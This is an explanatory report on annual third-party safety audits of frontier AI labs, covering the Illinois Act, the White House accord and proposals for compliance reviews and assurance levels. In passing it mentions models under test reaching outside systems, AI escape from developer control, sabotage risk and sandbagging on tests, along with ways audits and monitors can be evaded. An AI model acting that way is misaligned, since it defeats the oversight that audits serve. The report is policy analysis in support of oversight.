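# Annual third-party audits of frontier AI labs against published safety protocols

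## What an annual safety audit of a frontier lab is, and who must have one

In an annual safety audit of a frontier AI lab, an outsider with access to the company's internal records checks whether the lab has followed its published safety rules. The auditor compares the lab's conduct with stated criteria, records where it fell short and signs a report. Accountants have examined company accounts in much the same way for over a century, but few full safety audits of AI labs exist so far. Illinois law requires the largest labs to have these audits from 1 January 2028. Six companies have told the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

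A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. All three publish a safety framework, which sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test its models for, what safeguards it will apply if a model has them, and who decides whether to release the model. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has the Frontier Safety Framework. A protocol is a single commitment or procedure in such a framework that someone could check separately.

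OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a typical safety commitment. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches the capability level OpenAI labels "High" must have safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training make a known threat. An outside auditor could check parts of this with little dispute, such as whether OpenAI measured the capability before launch or whether the safeguards were running on launch day. It is harder to check whether the safeguards are sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and advises the company's leadership, so an auditor has to choose between checking that the group did its work and checking that it reached the right answer. Much of the disagreement over annual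 audits starts from that choice.

### Evaluations, reviews and audits

People often call any outside look at an AI model an audit, and much of it is something else.

An evaluation tests a model or a safeguard. To test a model against OpenAI's biological threshold, an evaluator might ask two groups of novices to plan the same laboratory task, one with the model's help and one without, and compare how far each group gets. The result describes that model under those test conditions, but doesn't show whether the company read it, believed it or changed anything in response.

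In an outside document review, a lab sends a draft framework or a written risk assessment to specialists, who tell the lab whether the reasoning holds and which threats it has overlooked. This can catch bad arguments but is poor at catching false premises, because reviewers who see only the document have to take its facts on trust.

An auditor checks whether a company kept the commitments in its safety framework, using records such as test logs, the minutes of the meeting where the launch was approved and the change history of the filter that blocks dangerous questions. Suppose a lab promises to finish its biological tests before release, but launches on a Tuesday and finishes testing on the Friday. The auditor would record a finding even if the model turned out to be harmless. A lab may also follow every protocol it wrote and still release something dangerous because the protocols were weak.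 An auditor can use evaluations and expert reviews as evidence of whether the company kept its commitments, and for some protocols will have to.

### How sure the auditor has to be

Writers on AI audits have borrowed accountants' terms for how much confidence an auditor's conclusion should give. There are two levels, and neither amounts to certainty. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low, then states positively that the company complied in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, much of it interviews and checks of summary records for anything unusual, and states only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest the company had failed to comply. Shareholders of a listed company usually get reasonable assurance on its annual accounts and, at best, limited assurance on its quarterly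 ones.

A hypothetical lab promises to test each model for biological risk before launch, then releases eight models in a year. For reasonable assurance, an auditor would probably check the test records for all eight, compare their dates with the deployment logs, and watch or repeat some of the tests. For limited assurance, the auditor might talk to the testing team, read eight summaries, and ask for the underlying records only where a summary looked strange. If the lab then announces that it "passed its audit", the public cannot tell which kind of audit it had.

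### The Illinois Act: who it covers and from when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* began as Senate Bill 315. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

A company must have an audit if it is a "large frontier developer", which means it meets two tests. First, it must have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Second, the company and its affiliates must together have had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. For a lab such as xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, the state would count the whole group's revenue. A company that meets only the computing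 test is a "frontier developer". It must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need an auditor.

The biggest labs very probably meet both tests, but labs seldom publish how much computing power a training run took, so the first official answer will come from the state. From 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The agency must publish a list of the companies that have filed. The definitions are not limited to companies based in Illinois.

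The framework and audit requirements start a year later, on 1 January 2028. From then on, a large frontier developer must have and follow a published framework and "annually retain" a third-party auditor. A lab that qualifies later gets a 90-day grace period. For example, if a company with a large enough model first passes $500 million in revenue during 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029 and its audit duty starts on 1 April.

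The Act sets no deadline for completing an audit and does not define the period an audit must cover. An auditor who began in January 2028 would have only a few weeks of conduct to examine under the new framework duty, so the first report covering a full year of that duty could hardly appear before early 2029.

### What an Illinois framework must address

The Act covers only catastrophic risk. It counts a risk as catastrophic if the lab's model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The harm must come from one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape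 from the control of its developer or user. Bias, privacy and the effects of chatbots on children are outside the definition, so an auditor could give a clean report to a lab with serious failings in any of these areas.

Within that field, a framework must describe how the lab approaches ten subjects:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
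2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying mitigations in the light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the mitigations against them;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs fresh disclosures;
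7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. running internal governance that makes sure all of this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

The Act requires labs to "describe" these subjects, but it doesn't set capability thresholds or prescribe safeguards. Under subject 5, a lab must explain how it uses outside testers, but this doesn't replace the separate requirement for an annual audit.

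### How a published promise becomes auditable

Under Section 10 of the Act, a large frontier developer must write a framework, put it into practice, keep to it and publish it where people can easily find it. The developer must also hire an auditor to check compliance with "the requirements of this Section". Together, these duties make the lab's own commitments legally binding. If a lab's framework says it will finish a certain test before every launch, then from 2028 a launch without that test breaches the framework and therefore Section 10, and the auditor has to take that breach into account when judging compliance.

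The audit covers more than the framework, because Section 10 also imposes other duties. A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. With each new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

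That last duty, the rule against false statements, may widen the scope of the audit. Without it, a compliance auditor could in principle check only whether the lab followed its procedures. With it, an auditor can hardly judge whether a lab misled the public about a safeguard without some view of whether the safeguard works. The Illinois General Assembly gave no guidance on how thoroughly auditors should examine this.

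The Act also does not specify whether the auditor must provide reasonable or limited assurance. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and describe whether the lab has "substantially complied". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are rules for auditing financial statements, and AI safety has no settled equivalent. A positive statement that a lab substantially complied sounds like reasonable assurance, but an auditor who did only the lighter work of limited assurance could argue that the Act allows it. Other clauses of Section 10 cover the records the auditor may see, financial ties between auditor and lab, the contents of the report, and how much of it the lab must publish.

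Because the lab writes the framework, it also decides much of what the auditor checks. A lawyer advising a lab in 2027 might well suggest making fewer firm promises and more statements of intent. The rule that a lab must publish and justify material changes within 30 days somewhat discourages it from removing commitments, but doesn't stop it from writing a vague framework in the first place.

### Penalties

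A lab that breaks the Act faces a civil penalty that depends on how serious the violation was. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. Violations include making a prohibited false statement and failing to have the audit done, publish a compliant document, report a critical safety incident or follow the lab's own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue under the Act. A lab that fails to file a disclosure statement faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day.

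To secure a penalty after a bad audit report, the Attorney General would still have to prove the underlying failure, because the report itself is not a listed violation. The penalty clause is also stricter than the audit standard. It covers any failure to comply with the framework, while the auditor reports on *substantial* compliance and material deviations, so a lab could in theory receive a favourable report and a fine for the same year.

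For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue and a $3 million fine is 0.6%. The percentages are far smaller for the leading labs, which have many billions in revenue. If the Act changes what these companies do, the fines are unlikely to be the main reason. A signed report that customers, insurers and journalists can cite may influence them more.

### California and New York

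California required large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks before Illinois did. Its SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, obliges them to publish a framework and exposes them to penalties if they break it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, also makes large developers publish their safety protocols. Neither law requires an audit. California's Attorney General can act against a lab that breaks its framework, but must first learn of the breach from an employee, a reporter, an incident or the lab's own disclosures. Illinois also requires a third-party auditor to check whether the lab is following its framework.

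### The White House accord

Six companies have accepted outside auditors sooner than Illinois requires, and without any law, under a short accord that their executives and President Donald Trump signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) states that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, and cites reports that Zuckerberg wrote the text. The accord applies only to the companies that signed, to the extent that it is binding at all, while the Illinois Act will apply to any company that meets the two tests.

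The text has fewer than 400 words and makes four substantive points, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Reporters have called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company commits to running "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and how well their behaviour matches the developer's intentions, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems, as Mascellino notes. An internal team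 then checks that the controls work, an outsider checks them independently, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces the accord's clause on outside scrutiny, which says each company will partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Both phrases give companies wide discretion. Because an evaluator tests models while an auditor examines a company, a lab could have met the commitment as worded in September by paying a testing firm to probe one safeguard. "As intended" most naturally means as the company intended, so an assessor could confirm that a filter blocks everything its designers meant it to block without asking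 whether that is enough. The reported wording does not mention published safety frameworks, so an assessment under the accord might not check whether a lab has kept its public promises.

The accord directly addresses operating effectiveness, meaning whether a control worked in practice. The Illinois Act addresses it less directly. It requires the auditor to assess the lab's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry them out, but does not specify how far the auditor must test that each control worked.

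Trump called the accord "morally binding". It states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

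The accord contained no dates. The White House published deadlines on the evening of 3 December, the day the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

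The December list, as Stan reports it, says "auditor" where the accord said "auditor or evaluator", which is slightly more precise. Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due. An auditor who signs on 31 December may have little to audit against until February, and will probably spend the first weeks helping to settle the criteria. This is fairly common in a first engagement, but it is a risk to independence, because an auditor who helps write the standard has a stake in finding it sound.

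Stan notes that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. A lab that signs a contract with an audit firm on December 31 will have met the deadline, whatever the firm does afterwards. The published commitments also don't specify how often an audit must recur, what level of assurance it should give, who counts as independent, or whether anyone outside the company will read the result.

Federal rules based on the accord could eventually satisfy the Illinois Act. Section 17 of the Act lets a lab meet the state's requirements by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated, provided the federal standard requires independent audits "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those in the Act. The accord cannot qualify now because it is voluntary, but its signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations"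 over time. If Congress or a federal agency did so using the accord's September wording, Illinois officials would have to decide whether an assessment by an "auditor or evaluator" is equivalent to the audit in Section 10.

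## The case for auditing a lab against its own published protocols

Neither the Illinois Act nor the White House accord specifies exactly what the auditor should assess, and researchers disagree. The narrowest proposal is that the auditor should check only whether the lab did what it promised in its safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They call this a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, in which someone judges whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. They avoid the word "audit" because audits tend to be more formal than the voluntary checks they have in mind, but most of their proposal would carry over to a mandatory annual audit.

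### Why ask the narrow question

Before an auditor can judge whether a model is safe, someone must decide how much risk is acceptable and which tests measure it. An auditor who checks whether a lab followed its own protocol doesn't need to make those decisions, because the lab has already chosen its thresholds, safeguards and decision procedures. The lab also has little reason to call the standard unfair, since it set the standard itself.

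A compliance auditor also avoids scientific disputes that the labs themselves can't resolve. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. If the developer can't tell whether its own model has crossed a threshold, an outside auditor is unlikely to do better. Krywko makes the more general point in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A compliance auditor could still check whether Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards that it says it uses when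 the evidence is unclear.

It is also easier to prove that a lab broke a commitment than that its model is unsafe. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and published the lapses it found. It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, a lapse anyone could confirm by comparing the two dates. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin for future scaling mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk, and it may well have been right, but outsiders could weigh that judgement only because the company had disclosed them.

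### What a compliance review might achieve

Homewood and colleagues expect audits to make labs comply more closely with their own protocols. Research in other fields suggests that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. None of this evidence comes from AI labs. Homewood and colleagues also expect audits to inform a lab's board, and staff who work on other projects, about whether colleagues are following the protocols. Both groups often know little more about this than the public does.

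The third benefit is assurance for outsiders, including customers, governments and rival labs. Rivals matter because some labs decide how much risk to accept partly based on what competitors have already released. This argument has become stronger since 2025. In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that all of the relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match their overall risk reduction and delay its most capable models until it can. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether this condition holds. Audits of the other labs would supply some of that information, although confirming that a rival had kept its promises would not show that the promises were strong enough.

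### How to run one

A lab that wants a compliance review has to make six choices. Homewood and colleagues suggest three levels of ambition for each.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with specialists in several fields |
| What they see | High-level governance documents | Also process records and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
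| How they judge compliance | Grade the framework as written | Test a short list of specific controls | Test a detailed list of controls |
| What the lab discloses | That a review took place | The overall result publicly; a summary privately to key outsiders | A summary publicly; detailed results privately |
| What the lab does about failures | Delays nothing | Delays some actions until a few key areas comply | Delays some actions until a wider set of key areas complies |
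| When | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, including for banks and defence companies, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but, as of May 2025, had never carried out a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour pairing a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm. They also considered consultancies, specialist AI audit firms, security auditors and law firms. A law firm could use attorney-client privilege to protect what employees tell it. This might encourage candour but could also help a lab keep bad findings out of court.

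The choice of evidence probably matters most. Suppose a lab has promised to finish its biological tests before each launch. Organisation charts and board minutes can show who was responsible for the tests. Approval emails and process documents show whether the lab built a sign-off step. The reviewer can find out whether staff follow that step by interviewing them and watching them work through a release, and can check system logs to see when the tests ran. Each further layer of evidence gives the reviewer more confidence but increases the damage if something leaks.

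To judge compliance, the reviewer can grade each commitment as the lab wrote it, break it into controls that are either in place or not, or rate the underlying processes on a maturity scale. Homewood and colleagues lean towards controls. They think maturity ratings probably go beyond what a compliance review needs, because the lab would have to define several levels of performance when only one counts as compliance.

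Homewood and colleagues believe that leading labs could manage either of the first two columns in a first review. But a review limited to the first column would show outsiders very little. An accounting firm would read the organisation chart and grade some loosely worded commitments, and the lab would announce that it had been reviewed. They concede that governance documents alone give limited assurance of compliance. The choices also depend on each other, since there is little point in hiring an evaluation firm and then showing it only board minutes.

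An annual schedule also has a drawback, because staff may behave well around the review and relax afterwards. A review timed to a major launch would at least produce good behaviour when it was most useful, but labs would probably resist it because it could delay the launch.

### What could go wrong

Reviewers with access to a lab's systems are a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Labs can reduce this risk by logging every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Reviews also cost money and take up staff time, and reviewers may reach the wrong answer, particularly if they hope to keep the lab as a client or sell it other services.

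Employees may also hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or stand to gain financially from a launch. The company's lawyers have reason to worry too, because a written record that the lab knew about a danger and did nothing could later help someone prove negligence. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous interviews and stronger protection for whistleblowers. At Anthropic, a reviewer could start with existing records, since the company's policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously and requires the company to document each report and update its board every quarter.

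Vague commitments pose a more basic problem for this kind of audit. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI described its risk thresholds as "speculative". An auditor can't tell whether a lab respected a threshold that nobody has clearly defined, and may end up certifying that the lab kept promises so loose that almost any conduct satisfies them.

### What labs have promised and published

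Anthropic has made the clearest promise. Its policy commits it to commissioning a third-party review "on approximately an annual basis" of whether it followed the policy's "main procedural commitments". The review is to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which is narrower than what Homewood and colleagues propose. For example, Anthropic also promises to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first version it deployed, but a reviewer who looked only at procedure might never test whether it had kept that promise.

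Homewood and colleagues noted the promise in May 2025, so it is at least 18 months old, and at least one review should have fallen due by now. As of late May 2026, Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy contained no result from an outside compliance review. Anthropic may have commissioned one and kept it private, because the policy does not require the company to publish the result or announce that the review took place.

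The same policy has much more detailed rules for outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve them. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and they may criticise the company freely as long as they keep confidential information secret. The promise of a compliance review is two sentences long and includes none of these protections.

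Outsiders have examined Anthropic's reasoning about risk more visibly than its compliance. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR has carried out several reviews of the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic has now started to give a METR team the kind of access employees have, and METR will publish its risk assessments.

Other labs have promised less. Homewood and colleagues report that by May 2025 G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, had also committed to compliance reviews. They add that OpenAI had committed to third-party audits of its security controls, which are only one part of its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits and urged Google DeepMind and Meta to introduce them too. No lab appears to have published the result of an outside compliance review of its whole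 framework.

An auditor may also have to choose between documents. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles legal requirements in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. An auditor hired under the Illinois Act might therefore check the Frontier Compliance Framework and not the better-known policy, unless Anthropic names both as its framework.

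### When the lab rewrites its own rules

Besides writing vague rules, a lab can withdraw a promise before it becomes hard to keep. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is a good test of how serious this problem is.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability thresholds and the safeguards each one required. The company called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place. Williams and Freund compared the old and new texts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and found that Anthropic had removed this language. They also found that a demanding security standard, meant to stop hostile states from stealing model weights, had changed from Anthropic's own commitment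 to a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments.

Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and how the company had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a single, much higher one. A suspicious reader would conclude that Anthropic raised the threshold just as its models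 reached it. However, the company had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that its policy didn't require one.

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to deliver some of the higher-level safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful labs paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work and that it had always been free to revise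 the policy. He accepted that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

Williams and Freund were fairly hostile to the new version at first, but on balance they now prefer an honest policy to one that the company wouldn't follow. They still think that without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also object that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress. One such goal was to build an internal system that could find ways round its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marked this goal as complete in October 2026, based on the company's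 own comparison. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of changing the standards they had set themselves by weakening pledges to pause. The institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change.

Version 3.0 is probably easier to audit than the version it replaced. An auditor can use dates and distribution lists to check whether Anthropic published a Risk Report within six months of the last one and, since July, whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted text. To check the old promise, an auditor might have had to judge whether safeguards kept risk at an acceptable level, the kind of judgment that supporters of compliance audits want to avoid. A lab can therefore become easier to audit while committing to less, and an auditor who reported only the pass rate would make this look like progress.

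Stricter audits could also make labs less frank. Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. An auditor who strictly enforced such a rule would strengthen that incentive. The auditor could confirm that the right people had met and reviewed the right tests, but would struggle to show that they had favoured the convenient answer.

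### What an auditor can do about weak rules

An auditor can hold a lab to the version of its protocol in force at the time. In 2024, Anthropic missed its three-month deadline for evaluations by three days. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. An auditor would still record the missed deadline as a finding, even though the new rule would allow the same delay.

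The auditor can also compare the framework at the start and end of the year and list every commitment that the lab weakened or dropped, with the lab's reason. Anthropic already publishes much of the material for such a list, including marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.4 and a section in its August *Risk Report* (2026) on changes to the policy since the previous report. An auditor's list would have been most useful for version 3.0, the biggest change. Anthropic's list of versions has no marked-up comparison for it, and the policy's changelog only calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation. Williams and Freund had to work out for themselves that radiological and nuclear risks had disappeared from the policy, and they found no explanation for it there.

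Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to flag any vague commitment that the lab needs to make more specific. Their example is a line in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before a final decision. Anthropic could not break that commitment, because "may" makes the consultation optional. Homewood and colleagues would replace the line with a condition that triggers the consultation. The current policy still has similar wording, saying that Anthropic "will usually also seek feedback from trusted external parties" on its Risk Reports, without specifying how often it can skip this step.

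An auditor should record a protocol that is too vague to test as untestable, and not count it as met. If a lab had 40 protocols, a report that it met 25, broke three and wrote 12 too vaguely to test would be much more informative than a statement that it had substantially complied. If the 12 became 20 the following year, readers could see that the lab was making its protocols vaguer.

This answers the complaint about vague rules better than the complaint about weakened ones. If a lab openly drops its most important promise, gives a reason and follows everything that remains, it has complied with its framework, and an auditor who checks only for compliance has to report that it did.

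## The case for auditing whether a lab's safety claims are true

An auditor who checks only compliance can overlook weak promises and can also miss that a lab has misjudged its own models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a wider audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The auditor would verify the lab's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against the lab's own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. A compliance check would be one part of this. The two proposals aren't really rivals, since Aidan Homewood, the first author of the compliance-review paper, also co-wrote this one.

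Suppose a lab announces that its new model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus, and cites a test it ran before launch. An auditor who checks compliance would confirm that the lab ran the test when it had promised to. An auditor who checks whether the claim is true would also read the raw results, rerun part of the test and assess whether the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

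Brundage and colleagues don't want to leave the checking of safety claims to the labs, because commercial pressure can push a safety team to sign off early and close colleagues may stop questioning each other's assumptions. Government testers in Britain and the United States have already found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Brundage and colleagues have to draw on other industries to show the dangers of self-certification, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters.

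They would also have auditors cover more kinds of harm than Illinois does. Besides deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and poor security, their list includes emotional dependence on chatbots and encouragement of self-harm.

### Why the audit should cover the whole company

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A lab runs many models, and an auditor who tests the public chatbot may miss a riskier version built for a single customer. The lab may change the filters or tools around a model after the audit, so the findings no longer apply to the product people use. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still do harm once someone connects it to other software and gives it a long task. A lab may also protect its public service well but store its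 model weights carelessly, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor checked.

Models that only the lab's own staff use are a particular concern. They may be more capable than any publicly available model and have broader permissions, and outsiders cannot test them unless the lab cooperates.

The auditor would therefore examine the lab's models and software, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because a lab that can't account for what its chips were doing may not understand its own activities, or may have trained a model that it didn't tell the auditor about.

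### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how confident they can be in an audit's conclusions. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Length | Scope | Typical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited assurance) | A few weeks to a few months | One AI system and the decisions about it | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; organisation chart; the company's written statements |
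| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months or more | One or more systems, and the company's wider practices | Some access to model internals; models with all safeguards removed; samples of training logs; safety documents; interviews in several departments |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All the company's activities | Full access to models and training data; internal messages about safety; any relevant employee |
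| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All the company's activities, with checks designed to catch deception | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; inspections at short notice |

At AAL-1, the auditor tests for dangerous abilities, makes some attempts to get round the safeguards and asks key staff who is responsible for what. These checks can find a model that writes working attack code or a safeguard that plainly fails. The auditor can't rule out abilities that only more sophisticated testing would reveal, systems the lab didn't mention, or deliberate concealment. The conclusions go out of date quickly and show little about the rest of the company.

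An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the lab's own tests, compares its release checklists with what staff describe in interviews, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. The auditor also looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. These checks can expose carelessness, selective reporting of good results, and gaps between policy and practice. They can miss secret training runs, sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas the auditor didn't sample.

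At AAL-3, the auditor stays for years, is allowed to examine anything, and reviews big training runs and launches as they happen. A lab would struggle to hide a major training run, or most other misconduct, from this auditor. It might still succeed if it tampered with the monitoring tools or if several parties colluded.

AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume the lab will cheat if it can. Several independent teams check each other's work, and whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting computing power the lab has hidden. The audit should detect even fairly small secret training runs. The auditor still can't rule out completely new methods of evasion or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this level from arms control and suggest it may one day help verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

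They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. That second group might include, for example, any lab that in the past year had produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They chose these levels largely for practical reasons. AAL-1 was already feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026, and they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if labs and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Higher levels also cost more, so they make most sense where a mistaken audit would do the most damage.

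AAL-1 looks too weak for an annual audit of a lab's protocols, though. The authors acknowledge that it can't detect gaps between a lab's documents and its actual practice, which even a narrow compliance auditor has to look for. A lab whose records described a test it had never run could pass. The authors also acknowledge that AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit under the standards of some other industries. An auditor working under the Illinois Act would probably need something close to AAL-2, at least for the most important protocols.

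Only some parts of an audit suit a yearly schedule. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, but examine launches and serious incidents as they occur. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest, such as the public service's day-to-day behavior. An audit conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed.

### What the auditor gets to see

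An auditor verifying a lab's safety claims needs the records and interviews that a thorough compliance review would use, along with incident reports and internal risk assessments.

The auditor also needs to test versions of the model without safeguards. If a model with safeguards refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the auditor learns that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the model could explain it without them. Someone who steals the model or bypasses its safeguards would get those unprotected abilities, so they set the upper limit on the harm.

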